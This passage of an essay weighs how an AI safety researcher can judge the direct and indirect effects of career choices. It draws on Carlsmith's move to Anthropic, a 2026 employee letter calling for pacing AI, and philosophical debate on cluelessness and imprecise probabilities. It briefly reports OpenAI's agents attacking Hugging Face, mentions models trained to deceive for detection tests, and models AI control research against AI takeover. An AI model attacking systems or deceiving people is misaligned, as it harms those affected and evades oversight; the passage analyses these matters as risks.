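| AI systems have interests of their own, which methods of control harm | Research on AI consciousness, though experts may not agree on how to interpret it |
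| Weak research gives companies or governments a false sense of security | Decisions to release a model that cite the research |
| Rapid growth makes the field less honest and less careful | Records of how often published claims turn out to be wrong |
| Safety research, funding or training speeds up AI capabilities | Use of the methods in products, and the careers of former trainees |

The researcher can't conclude from a list like this that safety work probably does harm, because someone could write an equally long list of ways it might help. Some of the risks also trade off against each other. Concentrating control over AI in a few hands makes authoritarian rule more likely, while spreading it widely makes misuse more likely. Any policy that shifts this balance will reduce one risk and increase the other, so noticing that it could backfire isn't enough to judge it.

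She can use the list to check a particular plan. If her job would be to write safety plans for existing techniques, she should worry that the plans could create a false sense of security, and she could ask whether companies have cited similar plans when releasing models. She has much less reason to worry that her work would make AI systems hostile.

### Joe Carlsmith goes to Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He explains the decision in unusual detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He took the job even though he thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future. He also believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and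 that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try.

His main reason is the direct contribution he could make. He thinks the document will matter more as AI systems gain influence, and that his background suits him to the work. He gives some weight to the objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey such a document, in which case improving the text achieves little. But he thinks that systems could also cause a catastrophe while following their instructions, and that the document's content may affect how well they obey it. He also expects to learn a lot from seeing how a leading company works, after years of writing about AI companies from outside.

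Most of the indirect effects he discusses count against the move. Anthropic may do more harm than good by intensifying the race. He tentatively thinks it does more good, because he feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he says the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He also doesn't think Anthropic's overall effect settles whether to make the move, since one person can do good inside a harmful institution.

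Carlsmith accepts one downside of joining Anthropic, which is that it adds to the concentration of safety researchers at one company, but he tries to reduce some of the others. He agreed in advance that Anthropic would have to approve only his public writing about his work there, so that the company wouldn't restrict what he says in public. He also published his disagreements with Anthropic to avoid lending it more legitimacy than he intends. But people who hear only that a prominent critic of AI development has joined Anthropic won't see those disagreements, and he concedes that some of this false impression may be inevitable.

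One critic said the post reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused Carlsmith of straining to defend a decision he knew was wrong. The critic also said he had ignored an obvious alternative, working against such companies from outside, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. Another reader replied that Carlsmith might weigh the arguments differently.

The accusation of bad faith is weak, because people often act against serious objections that they have stated fairly. The point about alternatives is stronger. Carlsmith discusses the argument that people can restrain AI development better from outside the companies, and he answers that companies can also help by sharing evidence of danger or supporting regulation. However, he declines to explain how he compared Anthropic with his other options. Those options determine what he gave up by joining, so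 readers can't check the most important part of the calculation.

Other readers asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in a company whose safety decisions he might influence. He replied that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly because he could donate the money and partly for personal reasons such as financial security and perhaps having children. An Anthropic employee wrote that the value of his own shares hardly affected his decisions, and another reader answered that people can't observe all the influences on their own judgement.

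Carlsmith set one condition that could show he was wrong. If he can't do roughly as much public writing as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, but he doesn't say in the post what would have to happen first.

### A letter meant to change what others do

Almost all the value of signing a letter lies in its effect on others, since signing produces no research. The 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of deliberately slowing AI development. They warned that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included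 Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at another company, signed the letter because it helps create common knowledge. Suppose a thousand employees each want a way to slow down, but each will say so only if five hundred others do. Nobody speaks, and everyone may conclude that they are almost alone. If all the names are published at once in a letter, nobody has to go first, and afterwards each person knows how many others agree and that the others know this too.

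The letter's requests had to be modest to attract so many people. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praises it for requesting only preparation, which allowed people to sign even if they didn't want a slowdown yet. This also makes the signatures less informative about whether signers support a slowdown. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

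One more signature also adds much less than the average signature. The total had reached 1,224 by the following day, and news reports would still have described "more than 1,000" signatories with one fewer. But an early signature, or one from a chief scientist, may have persuaded others to sign.

The letter is evidence against Karnofsky's claim, made a year earlier, that the AI race is not mainly a coordination problem because too many of the competitors have no wish to slow down. The signatories describe a coordination problem, and many of them hold senior positions at the competing companies. But they signed as individuals, and some of those who decide how fast a company moves may still want to race. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment on the letter.

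### What followed the letter

Gold reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support at once. On the day her report appeared, Altman said in a podcast interview that the industry might have to pace AI development. He was responding to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which the company had disclosed the week before.

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits on the pace of progress, and international coordination. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other developers backed him but policymakers' reactions were mixed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the main AI companies, then recommended similar steps. By early December, according to Zvi's *AI #197*, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators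 and OpenAI had announced that it would admit them in some form.

Anthropic also slowed some of its own work. It postponed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on the next model's capabilities, and it has moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to alignment and security.

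California also unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors, and a revised bill in Congress names self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar wants to go much further and has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

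The letter's influence on the language is documented, since Amodei took its title for his essay and linked to it when he stated his goal. Its influence on the rest is less clear. Amodei gives two other reasons for changing his mind, the speedup in AI progress since the summer and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Hashim and colleagues trace the alarm in November to a report that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, suggest that a new phase in the debate began with Amodei's essay on 12 September, more than six weeks after the letter.

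The letter may have made it easier for Amodei to publish the essay, because he already knew that senior people at competing companies agreed with him. Or the July attack may have led to both the essay and much of the support for the letter. Someone in the room when Anthropic decided to postpone its training run might know which mattered more. One of the 1,171 signatories could not work out from the same public events what their own signature achieved.

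### Success without less risk

A company that sells something nobody wants will run out of money, but a safety project can survive without making anyone safer. Brinkman and colleagues call this "hidden failure". A project may address the wrong problem, choose a solution that doesn't work, or carry out a good idea badly. It can still have users, citations and funding, which show that people have adopted it but not that it reduces risk. Brinkman and colleagues add that someone's friends may all think she is succeeding while she is making things worse.

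The usual signs of success are also less independent than they look. Funders ask experts for advice, experts notice what gets funding, and new researchers cite work that both groups admire. If they all share a mistaken view of the danger from AI, a project based on that view will do well on every measure.

The researcher also can't learn much about her contribution by waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs, even though that is the outcome that matters most. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her project works, and that if it does, it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. By Bayes' rule, her 50% estimate should rise to only 50.03% if no catastrophe occurs and fall to 49.7% if one does.

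Technical work provides better feedback earlier. Karnofsky thinks much of it now has clear goals. For example, researchers can train a model to deceive people and then test whether a method detects the deception. The test shows whether the method works on that model, but not whether it will work on a more capable system, whether companies will use it, or whether having it will lead them to take bigger risks. A researcher can therefore have excellent evidence about her technique without knowing much about how it will affect other people.

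### Two tests for rationalisation

With so little feedback, someone can keep believing almost any story about her indirect effects. The doctorate might start a new field, and the job might introduce her to the right official. If she already prefers one option, she can keep looking for effects that support it until she has enough to justify choosing it.

One test is whether she would cite the same indirect effects if the trend reversed. She might defend the doctorate by saying that AI is moving too fast to predict, so she should build skills that will be useful in any case. If AI slowed down, she might say that she now has plenty of time to use those skills. Her conclusion would be the same in both cases, although career capital is worth much less if AI arrives before she graduates. That suggests she is using the trend only to justify her choice, and that it has no influence on what she chooses.

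Amodei partly passes this test. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, he thinks extra time would be very useful. But he still argues for keeping Anthropic among the leaders because a leading company has more influence on the others. That may be true however fast AI advances. A company that accelerates the field does more harm, though, when safety work is already falling behind, and Amodei accepts that the trade-off has become sharper.

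The test can also give a false alarm, because some indirect effects don't depend on the trend. A good reputation among colleagues is useful in a slow decade or a fast one, so the researcher can reasonably mention it in both cases. She should be suspicious when an effect ought to grow or shrink with the forecast but her estimate of it doesn't change.

The other test comes from the doctor and researcher Gregory Lewis, who warned in 2016 against "surprising and suspicious convergence". He imagines a man who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When someone says she cares about human welfare instead, he replies that giving to the opera is best for that too. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the same charity were best by two such different standards. More likely, he chose an argument that lets him keep his original conclusion.

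A coincidence is more suspicious the less often it would occur without bias. Suppose the researcher compares five options and concludes that her favourite has the best indirect effects. If her preferences had nothing to do with those effects, an honest comparison would rank her favourite first 20% of the time. Suppose that someone who is rationalising would rank their favourite first 90% of the time. If the researcher starts with a 50% chance that she is rationalising, her conclusion raises that chance to 82%.

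Convergence is less suspicious when the two judgements have a common cause. People often enjoy work because they are good at it, which also tends to increase their influence on others. If an honest comparison would favour her preferred option half the time, the chance that she is rationalising rises only to 64%. Carlsmith can make a similar argument, since the philosophical training that makes him want to work on Claude's character also makes him useful there. But his training doesn't explain why the role should come with shares in Anthropic.

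People can also take this suspicion too far. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, treats Amodei's call for regulation as a way to put AI under the control of bodies with ties to Anthropic. When a company might benefit from rules it proposes, that is a reason to examine more closely whether the rules would reduce risk, but it doesn't show that they are bad. The waiting period Amodei proposes would delay Anthropic's own models too.

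The researcher can make both tests harder to evade by writing down which indirect effects would count, and in which direction, before she compares the offers. She could then ask a friend who would like her to take the job to look for its good indirect effects. If the friend finds as many for the job as she found for the doctorate, and neither of them can say which set is larger in effect, the indirect effects give her no reason to prefer the doctorate.

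## Does deep uncertainty undermine reasoning about indirect effects too?

If the researcher and her friend each list a dozen indirect effects and can't say which list matters more, several philosophers think it would be a mistake for her to treat the indirect effects as equal and choose on direct effects alone. Not knowing which of two totals is larger is different from knowing that they are equal, and whatever her work achieves directly will have further effects that she can't foresee. If these philosophers are right, her estimate of the direct effects is no more reliable a basis for choosing than her estimate of the indirect ones.

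### How the worry developed

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman thought most choices have hidden consequences on this scale. Anything that changes when people meet or conceive children changes who is born, and those people change who is born after them. So the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman meant this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. If that view were true, people would almost never know which action is right.

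Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many such cases are harmless. If the researcher catches a later train, the delay might lead to the birth of a future dictator or prevent it. She has no more reason to expect one than the other, so she can ignore both. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, a person has some reasons to think one option's unforeseen effects are systematically better, other reasons to think they are systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Founding a research field is an example. The field could attract people who make AI safer, and it could train people who go on to build more dangerous AI. These possibilities aren't symmetric, so the researcher can't assume that they cancel out.

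In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen applies the problem to charity. He argues that if indirect effects are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable, and we use a permissive rule for choosing under deep uncertainty called the maximality rule, many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists are hard to defend. Someone who cares about the whole long-run future may not even be able to show that she ought to prefer a charity that distributes malaria nets to one that grants wishes to sick children.

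### A range of probabilities instead of one

The maximality rule is for people with imprecise probabilities. Suppose the researcher thinks her evidence supports no single probability that transformative AI will come early, and that any figure from 10% to 35% would be equally defensible. In the first section's table, the job was worth 10 if transformative AI came early and 2 if it came late, while the doctorate was worth 1 if it came early and 5 if it came late. The doctorate therefore has the higher expected value at 10%, and the job has the higher expected value at 35%.

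| Chance of early arrival | Job | Doctorate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 4.6 | Doctorate |
| 35% | 4.8 | 3.6 | Job |

Under the maximality rule, she should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in her range. Neither offer meets this condition, so she should prefer neither, and the rule permits her to take either.

This differs from a tie, which any small bonus would break. Suppose her probability is exactly 25%, where both offers are worth 4, and the university adds a grant worth 0.1. She should then take the doctorate. If her probability is instead the whole range, the grant doesn't settle the choice, because the job is still ahead by 1.1 at 35%, the top of the range. To be better throughout the range, the doctorate would need a bonus of more than 1.2, and the job would need more than 1.8. Even if the doctorate included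 the training considered earlier, worth one extra unit if AI comes late, the job would still be ahead by 0.55 at 35%.

Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. It explains why people who accept imprecise probabilities aren't persuaded by the common reply to cluelessness that a person who can't compare two options might as well follow whatever weak evidence she has. Any evidence would be enough to decide between equally good options, but if the options are incomparable, she needs evidence strong enough to make all her probability assignments favor the same one.

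She could avoid this problem by averaging over the range, as she did when she gave equal weight to forecasts of 10% and 50% and got 30%. A defender of imprecise probabilities would ask what justifies equal weights. If she trusts the first forecaster three times as much as the second, her average is 20% and she should take the doctorate. If she trusts the second three times as much, it is 40% and she should take the job. Unless she has grounds for one set of weights, her decision still depends on an arbitrary choice.

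### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows what the possible outcomes are. In a series of forum essays in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that people who want to improve the whole future face unawareness, meaning that some important outcomes have never occurred to them and they can picture others only vaguely. "AI takes over", for example, covers an enormous number of possible worlds, some far better than others. He restated the argument for critics in *Cluelessness* (2026), using three premises to conclude that nobody can justify preferring any action to any other by impartially comparing their consequences.

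According to DiGiovanni's normative premise, the researcher's preference for the doctorate is justified only if she has grounds to expect that she would still favour it if she could add up all the consequences of both offers, for everyone affected, however distant. She doesn't have to be certain of this or put numbers on it. If she relies on the rule that building skills is usually sensible, she also needs a reason to think that people who follow the rule produce better total consequences.

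The conceptual premise is that two options are incomparable if someone understands their consequences too vaguely to have grounds for expecting either to be better, or for expecting a tie. Vagueness alone doesn't make options incomparable, since a person can know that the Eiffel Tower is taller than the Louvre without knowing either height. DiGiovanni's test is whether the option that seems better changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. He also rejects relying on a best guess. If someone can't weigh the evidence on each side, he argues, their feeling that one side is stronger is just one more piece of evidence to weigh.

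His empirical premise is that everyone's understanding of every pair of actions is this vague. His reasons are that people know little about how superintelligent AI would develop, how a civilisation spread across space would behave, or whether it would meet other civilisations, and that they get almost no feedback on such questions. They have also repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what helps, and they should expect to discover more. The possibilities they have thought of may be unrepresentative, because people notice ideas that interest them or that their friends discuss.

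To show how this could affect a real project, DiGiovanni models research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have the wrong goals. In his model, the project shifts probability between four long-run futures. He calls his numbers wild guesses and considers several combinations. The two below differ only in how good he assumes a future run by benevolent humans would be.

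| Long-run future | Change in probability | Value, first case | Value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals settles space | −2 percentage points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Expected effect of the project | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

With the other numbers fixed, the project does good if the benevolent human future is worth more than about 1.42, or roughly twice as much as the AI's. The threshold is this high because only half of the probability taken from AI takeover goes to benevolent humans. Many people working on AI safety would say that a good human future is worth far more than that, but DiGiovanni replies that they are picturing both futures too vaguely to know. Humans might be stubborn about philosophy or bad at cooperating,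 and an AI that took over might be better at both. In other combinations, he keeps the values fixed and changes how the project affects the probabilities, for instance by supposing that it makes companies complacent or intensifies the race between them. Those changes also determine whether the project does good or harm.

Greaves and Will MacAskill, who defend giving priority to the long-run future, doubt that reasonable beliefs are ever this imprecise. They don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which reducing AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how badly such work can backfire. The two sides disagree about how wide the range of reasonable probabilities is, and neither has a way to measure it.

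### Two reasons to ignore unknown effects

If the researcher could leave out the unknown effects, she could compare the job and the doctorate on the effects she understands. One argument for leaving them out is that they cancel out in expectation. On this argument, she has no idea which option the unknown effects favour, so she should expect them to favour neither.

This is right for the delayed train. But when the possible effects are large, they have to cancel very precisely before we can ignore them. Suppose a project does 1 unit of direct good and its unknown effects are worth either 1,000 or −1,000. If the chances are even, the expected net benefit is 1. If the chance of harm is 50.05%, the unknown effects have an expected value of −1, which cancels the direct benefit.

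DiGiovanni argues that nothing justifies such an exact balance. Suppose she has assumed the unknown effects of campaigning for the welfare of AI systems cancel out, and then realises that public sympathy could make it easier for a hostile AI to take over. This new worry should change her view of what else she may have missed, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the reasons for more pessimism exactly balanced the reasons for more optimism. One reader of *Cluelessness* thought this was great news, because if new discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we can correct the estimates and act on them. That would follow if the discoveries pointed clearly in one direction, but DiGiovanni claims they are ambiguous. His argument defeats the assumption of exact balance, but it doesn't show that every imbalance is too ambiguous to use.

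The other argument is that long causal chains deserve little weight. Paul Christiano, who helped develop learning from human feedback, has argued that a case with many steps loses all its force if any step is wrong. He thinks the general case for economic progress or better information would hold up even if our picture of the future were badly wrong. On this view, the researcher should mostly trust the simplest effects of her work.

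DiGiovanni accepts that any particular long chain is unlikely but points out that there are very many of them. If each link in a chain has a 50% chance of holding, an effect five links away has only about a 3% chance of happening. But if each event could have three further effects, there are 243 possible effects at that distance, and on average seven or eight of them will happen. Their total influence is small only if each is minor or if they mostly offset each other, and assuming that they offset each other brings back the cancelling-out argument.

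Christiano's argument still helps if the only objection to the job is one elaborate story in which her safety plan sets off a war. She can discount that story heavily because each step might fail, but this doesn't justify dismissing everything she hasn't thought of.

This difference was central to the 2021 forum exchange between Steven Byrnes and MichaelStJules, described in the first section. Byrnes would go ahead with a clearly beneficial project if all anyone can say about its indirect effects is that anything could happen. That is simple cluelessness, and he seems right, because the same is just as true of cancelling the project.

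Few AI projects fit his description, however, because people can name specific ways in which the indirect effects of safety research might help or backfire. These reasons give us some information about the indirect effects, but Byrnes's argument doesn't show how to weigh them. The clear direct benefit should decide the choice if the researcher can bound the indirect effects well enough to say that they are probably smaller, but not just because nobody has estimated them.

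### Building capacity for later

A researcher who doesn't know what would help might naturally put off the question. She can acquire skills, money and knowledge now and decide later, when she is wiser. This is the main second-order case for the doctorate. If this case withstood DiGiovanni's argument, the argument would strengthen the case for choosing by indirect effects.

The writer Brian Tomasik offered some historical support by imagining an altruist in 1800 who wanted to do as much good as possible. The altruist couldn't have foreseen AI, but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection, better institutions and wisdom would be valuable, and these still look like good guesses. DiGiovanni thinks this is weak evidence about the whole future, because human nature and economics largely determined how the next two centuries went, and an altruist in 1800 knew something about both.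 The test also depends on whose goals we use to judge success, since an altruist who wanted to save immortal souls might have seen two centuries of philosophical reflection as a disaster.

DiGiovanni's main objection is that building capacity has unknown side effects too. He separates ambitious forms, such as building a movement or gaining influence over AI companies, from quieter ones, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively. The ambitious forms plainly change the world before anyone uses the capacity. For example, helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might spread democratic values, but it might also speed up the race and make a catastrophe more likely.

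DiGiovanni thinks the quiet forms have the same problem. If the researcher saves her money for later, others may follow her example and fail to fund something urgent. If she spends her evenings studying which projects are robust, she may notice different options and attempt something worse than she otherwise would have. He admits that these worries can look like nitpicking, but he thinks this is only because people give special weight to the effects they intend.

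In *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* (2026), K. Kirdan replies that it is implausible that we are clueless even about the value of learning. Learning helps people achieve their goals in almost every area, and Kirdan sees no reason why impartial altruism should be an exception. Inventing a story in which learning turns out badly is not enough to show that trying to become less clueless is no better justified than acting at random.

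Kirdan also mentions that when people have imprecise probabilities, new information can make their beliefs less precise. Suppose the researcher's probability that her new field would do more good than harm is anywhere from 30% to 70%. Someone tosses a fair coin and truthfully tells her that it landed heads if and only if the field would do more good than harm. Before hearing this, she gave heads a probability of exactly 50%. Now her probability of heads is anywhere from 30% to 70%, and she has learned nothing about the field. Because of this effect, which philosophers call dilation, a person with imprecise probabilities would sometimes pay to avoid free information.

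Dilation needs an unusual connection between the news and the question, so it is a poor reason to avoid studying. Kirdan's reply seems right about learning that takes little time. Nobody can name a serious reason to expect the researcher's evening of reading about the weaknesses of existing safety techniques to harm the world more than an evening of television, and the remote possibilities on each side resemble those in the delayed train case. The reply is much less convincing for a four-year doctorate followed by a new field, where the possible harms are specific and well known.

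One entry in the competition described below defended education more generally. It argued that educated people can notice and correct mistakes, and that even selfish people have strong reasons to prevent the worst outcomes, so the good effects of education should outlast the bad ones. This is a reasonable argument for teaching people to read, but a weaker one for training people in AI research, because an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

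Time is a further limit. In one critic's model, a person explores for some years, discovers better options and then exploits the best of them. DiGiovanni grants that this beats staying with what one knows if there is enough time, but he thinks the time needed might be very long. Nobody knows how much time there is. As with career capital, the researcher still has to forecast whether she will have time to use what she gains.

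### Ordinary life, and sharp probabilities

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that everyone suffers from unawareness all the time. People choose jobs, start companies and raise children without precise models of the consequences, and are often surprised. We don't normally conclude that they had no reason to choose as they did. If unawareness doesn't make people clueless in these cases, Ngo sees no clear reason why it should make them clueless about doing good.

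DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. A person who eats a sandwich can't rule out every unknown danger, but she understands roughly how food affects the body and has eaten thousands of sandwiches safely. Claims about the whole future have neither kind of support. When Ngo's question came up again in 2026, a commenter asked what is missing. It might be a good theory of how social movements shape technology, or any way to test such a theory, since nobody can observe the far future. Or the effects that matter most might be ones that no theory would cover. If only the theory is missing, cluelessness is a temporary problem that research could solve. DiGiovanni doubts that even a theory of politics as good as 20th-century economics would be enough, because improving the far future is so unlike anything that people have tested such theories on.

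The same commenter questioned the record of reversals. People had warned by 2011 that drawing attention to a danger can make it worse, and by 2015 some were already applying the warning to AI safety organisations. The commenter argued that people had therefore misjudged a risk they knew about, and that calling this unawareness is misleading. DiGiovanni replied that they knew about the risk only vaguely and hadn't pictured how it would come about. He suggested that the clearest reversal is in animal welfare, where people who give up beef may eat more chicken, causing more animals to suffer. The distinction matters because the researcher can correct a misjudged risk by estimating it more carefully, which she can't do for a risk she has never thought of.

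Other critics reject imprecise probabilities altogether. One argument is that imprecise probabilities would let other people exploit her. Suppose she holds the doctorate with the small grant, swaps it for the job, and then swaps the job for the doctorate without the grant. Neither swap is against her preferences, since the job is incomparable with both versions of the doctorate, but she has lost the grant for nothing. DiGiovanni replies that she can foresee this and refuse the second swap, which is also compatible with her preferences. This protects her only if she remembers what she gave up and lets it affect her choice.

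Gregory Lewis, who warned about suspicious convergence, argues that people can extract useful numbers from evidence they can't fully analyse, because good forecasters comfortably beat chance even with snap judgements about complicated political events. DiGiovanni accepts that this record is impressive but objects that it comes from wars, elections and other events whose causes are fairly familiar. The same forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate. He also argues that intuitions about the far future might follow what is interesting or fashionable, and that the claim that they do even slightly better than chance needs evidence.

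The forecasting record is still useful to the researcher, because some of her questions resemble the ones in it. For example, whether companies will adopt a safety technique within two years is much closer to an ordinary political forecast than whether space should belong to humans or AI.

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* instead attributes unawareness to unfinished reasoning. Its author had all the relevant facts about an animal welfare question from the start and lacked only the reasoning that combined them. On this view, a new argument is like the result of a calculation one hadn't done, and a person's estimates are the current output of an unfinished computation. This explains why estimates keep changing, without appealing to anything mysterious beyond what we know. But the researcher needs evidence that the current estimate is likely to have the right sign, and this account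 doesn't provide it.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the worry to radical scepticism about the external world. If we had to give up every belief that we couldn't prove to a determined sceptic, we would have almost none left. Another critic argues similarly that a weak chess player can have a good reason to defend her king without knowing which move a grandmaster would choose. But the chess example also helps DiGiovanni, because millions of finished games show that defending the king tends to work. The researcher has no comparable record of attempts to steer the arrival of transformative AI.

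### The 2026 competition

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, which drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges awarded three prizes but withheld a larger one of up to $50,000, saying that the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. Their decision is only weak evidence that the critics failed, because the judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni himself and Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with key points in his series.

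Elliott Thornley won by arguing that some preferences are justified even when probabilities are imprecise. To illustrate, suppose the researcher has a third offer, a policy fellowship worth 3.8 no matter when AI arrives. The fellowship beats the job at a 10% chance of early arrival and beats the doctorate at 35%, so neither of the original offers is better than the fellowship across her whole range of probabilities. But the fellowship is never the best of the three, because the job and the doctorate are both worth 4 at 25%, and at any other probability one of them is worth more than 4.

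Now suppose she rolls a die, taking the job on a 1 or 2 and the doctorate otherwise. Before the roll, this plan is worth (2 + 8p)/3 + 2(5 − 4p)/3, where p is the chance of early arrival. The terms in p cancel, so the plan is worth 4 whatever p is. She can therefore justifiably prefer rolling the die to taking the fellowship, which contradicts DiGiovanni's conclusion that no such preference is ever justified. Thornley suggests ruling out options that are never best and choosing one that is uniquely best for at least one probability in the range.

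This refutes the most sweeping form of the claim, provided she can be confident that the fellowship is never best. It doesn't help her much with the original choice, because the job and the doctorate are each best somewhere in her range. Clifton also notes that, oddly, once the die has landed she no longer prefers what she got to the fellowship. A judge comments in *Results* that being best on one probability is weak support for an option that may be terrible on another. For example, working for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice on one view of the future and disastrous on another that favours campaigning for a pause.

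Thornley's test is also hard to apply to real choices. He argues that giving exactly $5 to a charity is probably never best, because it is hard to see how anyone could conclude that $5 does more good than both $4.99 and $5.01. Clifton worries that the same reasoning could rule out almost anything. Thornley replies that extreme options, such as giving away all one's money, have fewer close alternatives, so the reasoning may not rule them out.

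Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, criticises the maximality rule in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026). If a thousand probabilities favour the doctorate and one extreme probability favours the job, the rule treats the options as incomparable, just as it would if the probabilities were evenly divided. Vinding thinks justification should come in degrees. One of his examples of a graded measure is the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value, divided by half the combined width of the ranges. The job's range is 2.8 to 4.8 and the doctorate's is 3.6 to 4.6, so the midpoints are 3.8 and 4.1, and half the combined width is 1.5. The measure is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2, in favour of the doctorate.

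In this example, the midpoint rule gives the same answer as a single probability of 22.5%, the middle of her range. She would therefore need to trust the ends of the range, because raising the top from 35% to 45% would move the middle to 27.5% and make the rule favour the job. DiGiovanni replies that for total consequences the ends are hopelessly vague.

Another judge objects that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the verdict. Suppose that under four probability assignments, option A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1, and option B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's midpoint is 0 and B's is −1. If the rest of the world adds −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both, A's midpoint becomes −1 and B's becomes 0, although the difference between A and B under each assignment is unchanged. Vinding, who constructed this example, suggests that such a reversal might be acceptable when what matters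 is the range of possible totals. He adds that it can happen only where the maximality rule gives no ranking.

He also thinks a graded approach favours building capacity. Large, uncertain side effects would weaken the case for it but not eliminate it, and the purpose of building capacity is to be able to act on considerations nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni replies that this doesn't help if side effects still dominate the result. The other second prize went to a defence of bracketing, a rule for setting aside the effects one is clueless about.

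### Which premise carries the most weight

DiGiovanni expects the most useful criticism to target his normative premise and his rejection of best guesses. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* targets the premise, arguing that if it concerns the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, people may be able to reach that verdict indirectly. Yet someone can accept both the premise and the rejection of best guesses and still have many justified preferences. If the researcher's probability range for early arrival were 10% to 20%, the doctorate would be better at every probability in that range, and even the maximality rule would favour it. She cannot compare the offers only when the range extends past 25%.

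DiGiovanni's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the empirical premise. The range must be wide enough to cause disagreement about every pair of actions anyone might consider. He concedes that the ends of such a range are somewhat arbitrary, yet under the maximality rule they determine whether two options are comparable. One competition entry describes a way to test the premise. It starts with a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe and do nothing else, so a person is clearly justified in not pressing it. Realistic uncertainties and chances of backfire are then added one at a time to see where the justification disappears. DiGiovanni has to say that it always disappears before the example becomes a real choice.

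His evidence for this is strongest for effects on the very distant future, where nobody has a record of success, and weaker for the next ten years. To cover those years, he argues that AI could compress so much change into a short period that we may know as little about it as people in 1900 knew about the following century. This argument depends on a forecast of rapid AI progress, so someone who expects slower progress has less reason to accept it. And anyone confident enough in that forecast to rule out every comparison of near-term actions should presumably be able to use it to compare some of them.

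A person who accepts the empirical premise can't avoid the problem by relying on indirect effects instead of direct ones. Skills, knowledge and influence matter to an impartial altruist because of what people later do with them, so their total value depends on the same unknown future. If she rejects the premise, she still has to compare how reliable her estimates of the direct and indirect effects are.

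The argument also applies only to impartial concern for all consequences, across all of space and time. DiGiovanni doesn't claim that nothing matters or that people have no reason to do anything. The researcher can still have reason to keep her promises, tell the truth about her results and look after her family. She might also care especially about whether people alive today survive the next few decades. Then she wouldn't need to compare a galaxy run by humans with one run by AI, but she would still have to ask whether her safety plans might lead a company to release a dangerous model.

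## How should someone choose when neither kind of estimate can be trusted?

If the researcher limits her concern to people alive now and to the next few decades, she no longer has to compare one galaxy with another. But she still doesn't trust any probability of early arrival, and she doubts her estimates of indirect effects about as much. She has to answer both offers anyway. Statisticians, policy analysts and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing in this position, which differ mainly in what she may ignore.

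### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose transformative AI could arrive soon, late or in between. She can do urgent work (the planning job), build capacity (the doctorate), or mix the two, perhaps by working part-time while she studies. The payoffs are again made up.

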